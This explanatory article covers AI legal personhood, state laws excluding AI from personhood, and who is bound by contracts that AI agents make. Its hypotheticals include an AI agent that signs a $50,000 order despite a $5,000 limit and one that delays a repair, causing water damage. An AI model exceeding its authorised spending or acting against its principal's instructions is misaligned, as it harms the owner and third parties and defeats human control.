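# Whether AI systems can hold legal standing or act through human proxies in social institutions

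## What does it mean to have standing in law?

Legal personhood, also called legal personality, is the status of being able to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Human beings, companies, universities and states have it. Software ordinarily does not, even if it negotiates prices and places orders with little supervision. Much of what people do in institutions depends on this status. For example, a lease needs two parties who can owe each other something, a bank account needs a holder, and a lawsuit needs a defendant.

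An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It might take part in companies, courts, markets and governments in its own name. It might instead run a legal entity, typically a company, and act in that entity's name. Or it might make the decisions while people hold the official posts and sign the documents. What the law allows in each case, who pays when something goes wrong, and whether AI systems should have rights at all are separate questions. They all draw on the same few legal ideas, most of which are much older than computers.

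### A company, a ship and a river

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. A human being with this status is called a natural person. A juristic person is a non-human legal person that the law creates, such as a company, a city or a foundation.

The word "natural" in "natural person" is a little misleading. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that a human being's legal personhood depends on legal rules, just as a company's does. States withheld most of it from slaves and much of it from married women. Modern human rights law guarantees it to everyone from birth, a legal achievement that was not inevitable.

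A company is the standard example of a juristic person. Kurki traces the idea to Rome, where cities could own property and make contracts in their own name, and to the medieval Church. Monks could not own anything, so Pope Innocent IV declared monasteries to be fictional persons, which could own the land themselves. Kurki's modern example is a vet called Mary, who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., for her practice. If she buys an X-ray machine as Mary Inc., the company owns the machine and owes the price. Setting up the company gives Mary a second set of rights and duties, separate from her private one, but does not create a new being. Kurki calls such a set of rights and duties a legal platform.

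Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, in an action *in rem* ("against a thing"), and a court can arrest and sell the ship to satisfy the claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, explains that ships can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law makes the ship the defendant because it is there in the harbour. The ship's legal status goes no further than this. It cannot sign a contract or own its cargo, and it remains someone's property throughout.

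New Zealand's parliament declared the Whanganui River a legal person in March 2017, after more than a century of struggle by the local Māori people, who regard the river as an ancestor. *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes this as the first legislation in the world to do so for a river, and notes that the river can now sue those who harm it. The statute gives the river "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". It also transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river, according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*.

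A river cannot instruct a lawyer, so New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* created an office called Te Pou Tupua to act for it. According to Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga awa and other natural features of the land*, the bodies that act for the river and for Te Urewera, a forested region with the same legal status, are made up of representatives of the government and of the iwi, the Māori tribes.

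Kurki doubts that a parliament can make something a legal person by declaring it one. In a 2019 book chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, he argued that bodies of water are not legal persons, whatever a legislature or court says, because they have no value for their own sake and so nobody can owe them anything. His later book suggests that the dispute matters less in practice than it seems to. A statute could give the same rights to a management body named after the river, which might work in roughly the same way but have a different symbolic effect. For practical questions, such as who owns the riverbed or who can go to court over a chemical spill, it is safe to rely on the parliament's version.

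### Personhood as a bundle

Most lawyers have defined a legal person as anything that holds, or can hold, rights or duties. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and thinks it fails in ordinary cases. Animal welfare statutes arguably give animals rights, and slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, yet hardly anyone classes either as legal persons. Requiring duties as well as rights excludes animals, but it also excludes babies. A New York court used a definition of this kind in 2014 when it refused rights to chimpanzees because they cannot bear duties. A bare capacity for rights doesn't seem to be enough either. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence, and it would be strange to call her a legal person.

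His alternative is the Bundle Theory. On this account, legal personhood consists of many separable "incidents", and something is a legal person if it holds enough of them, though no fixed number or selection counts as enough.

Some incidents are passive, meaning the holder need not be able to act. They include protection of life and body, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, access to the courts and recognition as the victim of a crime. A newborn has all of these. Active incidents, which require some ability to act, cover the power to manage one's own rights without a representative, for instance by signing a contract, and responsibility under criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs).

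Kurki admits that the bundle theory has a drawback. It blurs the line between persons and everything else, which the Orthodox View draws fairly sharply. Another legal scholar, Raffael Fasel, has proposed keeping the simple definition and counting only fundamental rights. But the bundle theory's blurred line is useful for working out what a legislature might do with AI systems, because it directs attention to which powers and duties the legislature could assign. Leibo and colleagues go further than Kurki and suggest that societies could design new bundles as needed, such as "sanctionability without suffrage".

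Side by side, a child, a company, a river and an AI system hold very different shares:

| Part of the bundle | Young child | Company | Whanganui River | AI system, in ordinary law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Yes, with a guardian or trustee in charge of it | Yes | Yes, including parts of its own bed | No |
| Making contracts | Only through a guardian | Yes, through people who sign for it | Yes, through Te Pou Tupua | No; its deals bind the person who uses it |
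| Suing | Yes, through a guardian | Yes | Yes, through Te Pou Tupua | No |
| Answering a lawsuit | Yes, through a guardian | Yes | Yes, through Te Pou Tupua | No; claimants must find a person behind it |
| Bearing punishment | No, though this changes with age | In many countries, mostly fines | Liable on paper, though hard to punish | No |
| Holding office | No | Some posts, such as trustee | No obvious case | As a rule, no |

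Office-holding is not on Kurki's list, but it is likewise separable from the other items. A company may serve as a trustee in many countries but cannot sit as a judge.

The parts of legal standing are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki notes that an AI system could pay compensation only if it could also own property. Chesterman (2026) makes the same point in *From Slaves to Synths* about a self-driving car that is its own legal person. Its duty to pay damages would be an empty formality if it owned nothing. A legislature could still impose that duty without granting the car the right to own property, but an injured pedestrian who won a judgment would receive no money.

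### Personhood, capacity, standing to sue, moral status

People often use these four terms as if they meant the same thing.

Legal capacity is the power to change one's legal position by one's own acts, for instance by signing a binding contract. A two-year-old has legal personhood but almost no capacity. Capacity can also come in stages, as in a Finnish statute on religious membership that Kurki discusses. A small child's custodians decide which religious community the child belongs to. From the age of 12, nobody can change the child's membership without the child's written consent. From 15, the child can personally join or leave a community if the custodians consent in writing, and adults can do so without anyone else's consent.

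The term "legal capacity" has two meanings, which causes confusion. Lawyers in continental Europe often use it to mean only the ability to hold rights, which even a newborn has, while the UN convention on disability rights uses it to mean the power to make decisions about one's own affairs. The second meaning is more useful for discussing AI systems, because the power to decide is usually what is in dispute.

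Standing to sue is the right to bring a particular case before a court. When someone injures an infant, the infant has standing to sue and a guardian brings the case in her name. Animals usually have no standing to sue, even where a statute forbids people to mistreat them. Full legal persons can lack it too. For example, a company has no standing to sue over a contract between two strangers. Lawyers tend to shorten the phrase to "standing" or "legal standing", but "legal standing" can also mean recognition as a legal person, in whole or in part.

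Moral status is an ethical concept, distinct from legal personhood. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that someone could wrong it and not merely its owner. Companies are legal persons, though few people think they have moral status, while many people think animals have moral status even though the law does not treat them as persons. In his chapter, Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act, which a legislature passes to ban cruelty to household robots because people have come to think that they feel pain. If the robots do matter for their own sake, the ban gives them rights. But they are still property, and Kurki would not yet call them legal persons. He thinks they would probably qualify once nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

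Chesterman sorts the reasons for granting personhood along the same line. Instrumental reasons concern convenience, such as having someone to sue, and inherent reasons concern what the entity deserves. He finds neither sufficient for AI systems at present. The distinction is worth holding on to because the two kinds of reason support different bundles. A wish for someone to sue argues for ownership and liability, and does nothing to show that switching the system off would be wrong. (Whether personhood requires consciousness is a further dispute.)

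### Acting for someone else

Companies and newborns cannot sign documents themselves, so the law needs rules about people who act for others. An agent in law is a person who has authority to act for another, called the principal, so that the agent's acts bind the principal. When a letting agent signs a lease on a landlord's behalf, the landlord is the principal and must hand over the flat. An AI agent is not an agent in law merely because engineers use the same word.

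Attribution is the rule by which an act counts in law as a particular person's act. When a company's purchasing manager signs an order for a van, the buyer is the company, not the manager. Similar rules already cover much software. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model statute, and similar frameworks uphold deals made by electronic systems but do not treat the systems as persons. If an algorithm makes a mistake, the law treats the algorithm as an extension of its user, so the mistake binds the user much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

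Limited liability is the rule that owners lose at most what they put into a company. Suppose Mary puts $20,000 into Mary Inc., and the company fails owing its suppliers $100,000. She loses the $20,000 and keeps her house, unless she guaranteed the debts personally or used the company for fraud. Historians disagree about when the rule began. Kurki reports dates ranging from the early 1600s, with the East India companies, to the 1930s.

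### An AI agent that lets flats

Suppose an AI agent rents out twelve flats. It writes the advertisements, picks the tenants, sets the rents and pays the plumber. One winter it puts off a repair to save money, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins a tenant's furniture.

If the AI agent lets the flats in its own name, the lease names it as landlord. Under ordinary law, that lease has no legal landlord, because the software cannot own the flats or answer the tenant's claim. A court would look for whoever owns or operates the software. For the lease to work as written, a legislature would have to give the software the power to own property, make contracts and answer lawsuits.

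A legislature could grant AI systems legal standing by degrees. Kurki grades such arrangements by how separate the AI system's rights and duties are from everyone else's, how far other people can cancel its deals, and how often someone else is liable for harm it causes. A cautious legislature might let the software sign leases, give its operator a week to cancel each one, and make the operator pay for burst pipes.

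A company could own the flats instead, with its name on the lease. The tenant would then have a defendant with property worth pursuing. The AI agent would still choose the tenants and put off the repairs, so this would be an AI-run company, meaning a company whose ordinary decisions are made by an AI system, whoever owns it. If the claims exceed what the flats are worth, limited liability protects the shareholders' other assets.

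A retired bus driver owns a block of flats and signs whatever lease an AI system drafts. He is a human proxy, a person who holds the post or signs while an AI system makes the decision. In law he is an ordinary landlord, so the tenant sues him and his own savings are at risk. He may well think he works for the software, but he is not legally its agent, because an agent needs a principal and ordinary law does not recognise the software as a person his signature could bind.

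## Does any legal system treat an AI system as a person today?

Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that no court or jurisdiction has recognised a robot or an AI system as a person, except possibly Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. The government made the announcement at a technology investment conference and has never released a supporting document. Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt.

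Better evidence comes from court cases in which people asked for much less than AI personhood and lost. A few American states have also tried to settle the question in advance.

### Stephen Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS, which he says devised a food container and a flashing emergency light without a human inventor. From 2018 he applied for patents in several countries and named DABUS as the inventor. He sought the patents for himself, as the machine's owner, so even if every application had succeeded, DABUS would have been credited as the inventor but would not have owned the patents.

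After the US patent office turned Thaler down, he asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, to decide whether software can be an "inventor" under the Patent Act. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the judges held that it cannot. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word the Supreme Court had already read, in another statute, as ordinarily meaning a human being. The Act also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", not "itself". Thaler argued that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation, but the judges thought the text too clear for policy arguments to matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2023.

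The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in December 2023, holding that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Thaler also argued that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The court replied that this old rule covers new physical things produced by existing ones, and an invention is not a physical thing. It remarked that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

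His copyright case concerned *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that another of his systems produced. He named the system as the author and himself as the owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act does not define "author", so the judges inferred its meaning from the Act's other rules, which make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright belongs first to the author, who must therefore be able to own property. It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, it can pass to a surviving spouse and children, and the owner must sign to transfer it.

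Thaler pointed out that companies can count as authors when their employees create a work. The court answered that this rule credits an employer for work that a human made. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the judges refused to consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office the opposite. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take this case too.

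Stephen Thaler had more success in South Africa and, briefly, in Australia. South Africa's patent office, which does not examine whether an invention is new, registered a patent naming the AI system DABUS as the inventor in 2021. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor the same year, reasoning that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can describe either a person or a thing that does the job. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision in 2022.

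These judgments interpret the words "inventor" and "author" in particular statutes, which a legislature could amend. None holds that an AI system could never be a legal person. The copyright judges started from the premise that a machine cannot own property. The Australian judge's view shows that a court could call a machine an inventor without making it a person.

### Why an AI system cannot sue

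Thaler brought every one of these cases in his own name. DABUS could not have brought them, and the closest precedent involves a monkey.

In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took several photographs of itself with wildlife photographer David Slater's camera. After Slater published them, the animal rights group PETA sued him for copyright infringement on behalf of the macaque, which it named Naruto. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether an animal could bring such a claim.

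Following its earlier decision in a case about whales and dolphins, the court accepted that nothing in the Constitution stops an animal from having a case in federal court. But it ruled against Naruto because an animal has standing to sue under a statute only if Congress has plainly provided for it. The Copyright Act does not mention animals, and its references to an author's children, widow or widower suggest that Congress had humans in mind.

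Many statutes don't mention companies, yet companies can sue under them. The judges explained this by noting that the law has long treated companies as persons, and that humans form and own them. An AI system has no such history to rely on. Federal procedure is also an obstacle. Whether a human being may sue depends on the law of the person's home state, and whether a company may sue depends on the law under which it was formed. Any other plaintiff generally must be recognised by the law of the state where the court sits, and no state recognises software as a party.

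An AI plaintiff would also need someone to speak for it. Courts let a "next friend" bring a case for someone who cannot do so, such as a child, but the friend normally needs a significant relationship with that person. The Ninth Circuit found that PETA had not shown one with Naruto. By then, PETA had settled with Slater and asked the court to drop the appeal, although Naruto was not a party to the settlement. Someone suing in the name of a chatbot would face the same suspicion that the case serves the friend and not the plaintiff.

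The monkey's case is an imperfect precedent for AI systems. An animal can be hurt, which gives a court an injury to consider, but it is disputed whether an AI system can suffer an injury of its own, so its position is weaker than the monkey's. A legislature could change the result by adding a sentence to a statute.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would be responsible for compensating people for the damage they caused. The resolution also asked the Commission to consider other ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

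The resolution was not law. The proposal was mostly about compensating victims if a robot one day caused harm through a decision that nobody could trace to a careless manufacturer or owner.

More than 150 experts in law, robotics and related fields objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament had an inflated idea of what robots could do. They also rejected each existing model of legal personhood. They argued that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. They thought the company model didn't fit either, because human beings direct a company.

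The second of these objections is weaker than the first. Legislatures can design juristic persons as they please, and could require a human representative for a robot as New Zealand did for its river. The more damaging criticism came in 2019 from the Commission's expert group on liability. It argued that someone would have to fund an electronic person, and that this funding would in effect cap the victim's compensation. Victims would then try to sue the people behind the robot, as creditors do with companies that have no assets, and courts would again have to decide which of those people were liable. The group concluded that existing persons could and should be liable for harm from autonomous systems.

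The European Commission never proposed legal personality for AI systems. In October 2020 the European Parliament dropped the idea in a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on those who develop, sell and use AI systems.

### Four American statutes

Some American states have passed exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems are not, or may not become, legal persons. Published counts of these laws differ. *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, from the news outlet SAN, names three states that have passed one. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four, and Liebman counts only two. Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, gives a figure of at least nine, but this includes bills as well as enacted laws.

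Judging by the statutes' wording, four US states have laws that exclude AI systems from legal personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Only the Idaho and Utah laws bar anyone from granting personhood to an AI system.

Idaho's law came first, in 2022. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The provision is in the part of the code on who may be a party to a lawsuit. AI was a minor concern. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told colleagues about an orangutan that had been granted personhood abroad before coming to Florida, and about a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to get workers' rights. Liebman's account of the hearings shows that the law was hard to draft. Nichols's first version covered "animals" and "inanimate objects" without qualification,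 which arguably included human beings and companies. Within a week she presented a new version that added "nonhuman" and protected companies, cities and other existing legal entities.

Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list, which includes weather and astronomical objects. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant or recognise legal personhood for anything on the list. Governmental entities include courts, agencies, local councils and the legislature. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of either an individual or a person other than an individual. An AI system therefore cannot have the legal status of a human being or of a company.

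It is less clear whether a single right would count as personhood in Utah. Davis notes in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that state law already treats pets as something like legal persons for one limited purpose, ensuring that money left for their care is spent on it. One senator who backed H.B. 249 suggested that the legislature could still give the Great Salt Lake rights, so long as it didn't call the lake a person. The same reasoning might allow a narrow right for an AI system, but no court has decided the question.

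As enacted, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changes the definition of "person" in the state code to exclude artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements. The bill as introduced was much harsher. It barred AI systems, corporations and government bodies from personhood "or any right personhood entails", with an exception for those that already had it. Legislators removed all of this language.

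Tennessee's law has a similar history. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) set out to redefine several terms, including "life" and "natural person". A Senate amendment, which LegiList's *SB 837* records, cut the bill back to the word "person". That word no longer covers artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. (The tracker of the law firm Orrick still lists the wider set of terms, but it gives the effective date as 23 April 2026.)

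The Tennessee bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. A volunteer-style wiki is weak evidence on its own, but the law's status doesn't depend on his signature, because a Tennessee bill can also take effect without one.

In North Dakota and Tennessee, the general definition of "person" excludes AI systems unless the context requires otherwise. A judge should therefore read an ordinary statute that gives a right to "any person" as excluding them. Either legislature could still include AI systems in a new statute on, say, bank accounts without repealing anything. AI Frontiers describes all four statutes as bans on AI legal personhood, which is too strong for these two states.

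Because all four are state laws, they also cannot change who counts as an inventor under the federal Patent Act. None addresses whether software may run a company that is itself a legal person, and none has been tested against legal forms created elsewhere for AI-run businesses, such as the ones proposed in Delaware and Argentina.

### The bills that have not become law

Oklahoma's HB 3546 would have barred any grant of personhood to AI systems. According to BillTrack50, it would not have affected existing companies and cities. The state House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it appears to have died in the Senate. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows a last action on 21 April, when the bill was waiting for a floor vote. The session ended in May, and bills do not carry over into the next legislature. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the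 sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking in June about bringing back some of his AI ideas in new versions.

Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin went further. Missouri's *HB 1746*, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, would have declared every AI system non-sentient for all purposes of state law. No AI system could have been a spouse, owned property, or served as a director or manager of a company, and any appointment to such a post would have been void. Missouri's *HB 1769* is nearly identical, and AI Frontiers describes similar clauses in Ohio's HB 469 and Wisconsin's AB 959. In September 2026, AI Frontiers did not list any of the three states among those with enacted laws. The Missouri and Wisconsin legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then. Ohio's bill lapses when the current legislature ends on 31 December 2026, unless it passes first.

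| State | Effect on personhood | Declares AI non-sentient | Bars AI by name from property and company office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars any grant | No | No | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Narrows the definition of "person" | No | No | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars public bodies from granting or recognising it | No | No | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Narrows the definition of "person" | No | No | Law since April 2026 |
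| Oklahoma | Bars any grant | No | No | Passed the House, apparently died in the Senate |
| Missouri | Narrows the definition and bars any grant | Yes | Yes | Not enacted |
| Ohio | Bars recognition | Yes | Yes | Not enacted as of September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Bars all rights and responsibilities | Yes | Yes | Not enacted |

The party split over these bills has narrowed as the focus has shifted to machines. In Idaho and Utah, where debate was mostly about rivers, zoo animals and farm animals, Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the two bills and 5 against, while Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. Tennessee's bill, which covers only machines, passed the state House 93 to 2, and Oklahoma's had Democratic co-sponsors. Opposition to personhood for software seems to be popular with both parties.

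### Do the supporters' reasons hold up?

The main reason sponsors now give is accountability. Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that a company whose self-driving car crashed might otherwise blame the car. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody should use AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability".

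No state treats a self-driving car as a person, so a company that blamed its car would be blaming its own property. The argument that a company could blame its car is therefore wrong about current law, but it is a sound warning about what personhood could do. Sital Kalantry and Michael Froomkin, two law professors who spoke to SAN, both thought that making a program a person could shield its maker from liability. An exclusion law prevents this before anyone has tried it.

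But it closes only one way for a company to avoid liability. The company can still argue that nobody was negligent, or put its AI business into a subsidiary with no money. None of the four enacted laws has a rule about who pays. Froomkin thought a more pressing question was whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service, because the liability rules are very different and people who want to sue have to argue over that question first.

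The Missouri bill did address who would pay for harm caused by an AI system. It would have made the owner or user responsible, whether the system was used as intended or misused, and would have let courts hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary. Developers would have been liable for defects and negligence, but not for misuse alone. These clauses, rather than the ones about sentience, would have dealt with Maynard's car crash.

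Marriage is the other recurring worry. Maynard cited reports of people trying to marry AI companions. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives other examples, such as robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots run as election candidates, including in Wyoming. AI Frontiers notes that no jurisdiction lets anyone marry an AI system, so a ban changes nothing for now. A legislature that expects problems could address them with a short statute refusing to recognise such marriages, including foreign ones, without deciding whether an AI system may ever hold a bank account.

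Some sponsors have a reason that doesn't depend on consequences. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett bases his bill on the doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and has said that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. No finding about AI systems could count against this view. But it is a reason to deny them the status of human beings, and a legal person need not be human. Companies have been legal persons for centuries.

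### Are the laws premature, and can anyone undo them?

AI Frontiers opposes the exclusion laws but agrees with their supporters that today's large language models probably should not be legal persons. It objects that a broad ban rules out arrangements that might prove useful later, such as a limited status that makes an advanced AI agent easier to hold to the law. Delaying a ban also seems to do little harm, since AI systems have no rights for it to take away. Supporters could answer that passing a ban early does little harm for the same reason.

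Rost objects that none of the laws or bills he surveyed expires after a set time or provides for a scientific review. He writes that every such law closes the question permanently. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has changed.

"Permanently" is an exaggeration, because these are ordinary statutes that an ordinary majority can repeal. Even Utah's attempt to bind its legislature would probably fail, because one legislature cannot normally bind the next. Still, repeal takes time and political effort, and few legislators will want to be known for giving rights to robots. An expiry date would force a vote that might otherwise never happen, and the statutes' supporters would lose nothing in the meantime.

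His stronger objection is that a statute declaring AI systems non-sentient for all purposes gives a legal answer to an open scientific question, and would remain in force if the scientific answer changed. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The objection applies fully to the Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills, but not to any of the four laws in force, because none of them mentions consciousness. Rost's essay also describes the Oklahoma measure as a consciousness bill, but BillTrack50's summary of it covers only personhood.

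The Idaho and Utah laws take away judges' power to develop the law on AI personhood case by case. Judges were unlikely to recognise an AI system as a person anyway, since American courts have consistently refused to treat animals as persons and have often added that such a change is for the legislature.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025. It argued that the legislature had violated the separation of powers by dictating legal conclusions to the courts. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group lacked standing to sue and was asking judges to make policy. The trial court dismissed the case that May, holding that it was not a dispute the court could properly decide. It therefore did not rule on whether a legislature may forbid judges to recognise a new kind of person.

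## When an AI system acts for someone, whose act is it?

The law has to treat whatever an AI agent does as some person's act or as nobody's. Contract law is fairly settled, and treats a deal made by software as the deal of whoever was using it. Attribution is harder when an AI agent causes damage that nobody asked for.

### The rules for "electronic agents"

Companies' computers were already sending each other purchase orders in the 1990s. This worried lawyers, because a contract needs an agreement between two parties and no human had agreed to these particular orders. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, removed most of the doubt. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has enacted this model statute.

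UETA uses "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing it. Despite the name, the program is not an agent in law. Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two programs can form a contract between their users "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program and a person can also form a contract, such as when a shopper clicks a button that she has reason to know will complete the purchase.

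Section 14 of UETA establishes that there is a contract, and section 9 addresses whom it binds by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment explains that a person's acts include what her electronic agent does, because the program is her tool and people are generally responsible for the results of using their tools. The drafters also expected that AI might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt.

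Under UETA's rule on mistakes, Section 10, a human being can cancel a transaction if she makes an error while dealing with someone else's program and the program gives her no chance to correct it. This rule doesn't cover errors made by a person's own program.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers interstate and foreign commerce, so it applies in New York as well. Under the Act, a contract cannot be challenged solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so that depends on other law.

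Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law on agents and principals, only a person can be a principal or an agent. A computer program is an "instrumentality" of its user, and if it malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned. The passage begins with "At present", which limits it to the law as it stood at the time.

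### The UN model law

These American texts are more than twenty years old. In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that covers AI systems whose output their users cannot predict. The General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Like UETA, it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

The two sides of a contract may agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an output is. If they haven't, article 7 attributes the output to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". It isn't always obvious who that is, because a shop may rent its purchasing software from a company that also runs it. Under the official guide, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text, it is the person with the strongest link to the action. Factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who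 benefited from the deal. The user need not know about the system's individual steps, and the court need not work out what she was thinking.

The person an AI system acts for cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. The drafters kept the word "decision" out of the article that recognises automated contracts, in case it suggested that these systems had either.

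Attribution only identifies the person behind an output. Ordinary contract law then determines what she owes and whether she can get out of the deal. The model law offers countries an optional rule for unexpected outputs, article 8. Under it, the other party may not rely on an output if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. Article 8 is optional because of a view, recorded in the guide, that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with domestic contract law.

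Businesses can settle much of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not adopted as of the May draft.

### A $5,000 limit and a $50,000 order

A café owner tells an AI agent to buy kitchen equipment for up to $5,000. The agent finds a supplier and signs an order for $50,000. Does she owe the supplier $50,000?

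Under the tool theory, which underlies UETA and the UN model law, she is probably bound by the order because it is her act, just as if she had typed it. Her $5,000 limit was an instruction to her own equipment, and the supplier had no way of knowing about it. She can still ask a court to let her out of the deal because of a mistake. American courts may allow this if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. But they usually refuse if the mistaken party took the risk of a mistake, and a court could well decide that someone who lets software sign without checking took that risk.

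The rival theory treats the AI agent as something like an agent in law, so the question is whether it had authority to sign. It had no actual authority, because the owner had set a limit of $5,000. It might have had apparent authority, which exists when something the principal said or did led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could sign. The agent's own statements about its authority are not enough. If the supplier dealt only with the AI agent, and the owner had done nothing to suggest that it could spend so much, the owner is not bound.

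| What happened | The AI agent as a tool | The AI agent as something like an agent in law |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had told the supplier that the software does all her buying | Bound | Bound |
| The supplier had never heard from the owner, and the order looked normal | Bound | Not bound |
| The supplier had seen the $5,000 limit | Probably not bound, because the supplier knew of the mistake | Not bound |
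| The owner found out about the order and kept the equipment anyway | Bound | Bound, because she approved it afterwards |

The theories lead to different results only when the supplier is innocent and a stranger to the owner, but this is true of much online trade.

The agency theory fits how people now use software. They give it instructions in plain English and a good deal of discretion, as they would an assistant but not a cash register. The theory also gives the $5,000 limit some legal effect. But it doesn't account for an agent's own liability. A human assistant who signs without authority is normally liable to the supplier for having claimed to have it. An AI agent has no money to pay, so the supplier would bear the loss unless a legislature made someone else liable.

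The tool theory looks like the better default because the café owner chose the software and could have put the limit on her payment card, while the supplier could have done neither. This default is harsh on her if the software was badly made. The model law leaves her free to claim against the company that provided the software, but how much she recovers may depend on terms of service she clicked through.

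Article 8 might help her in a country that has enacted it, if the size of the order should have made the supplier suspicious, for example because the café ordered ten times as much as it had before. She would also have to show that she could not reasonably have expected the order. That would be difficult, and it will get harder as people hear more often about AI agents exceeding their instructions.

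### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

The rules on mistake depend on what the parties knew, and a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

B2C2 used software to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. The exchange's software then began closing out the positions of two customers who had borrowed to trade, and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set that price in B2C2's software in advance as a fallback for a nearly empty market. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

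Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers would never knowingly have paid such prices. In Singapore this defence works only if the other side actually knew about the mistake. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he had set the price expecting that only someone acting by mistake would accept it, and meaning to profit from that. The majority found that he had not, so the contracts stood.

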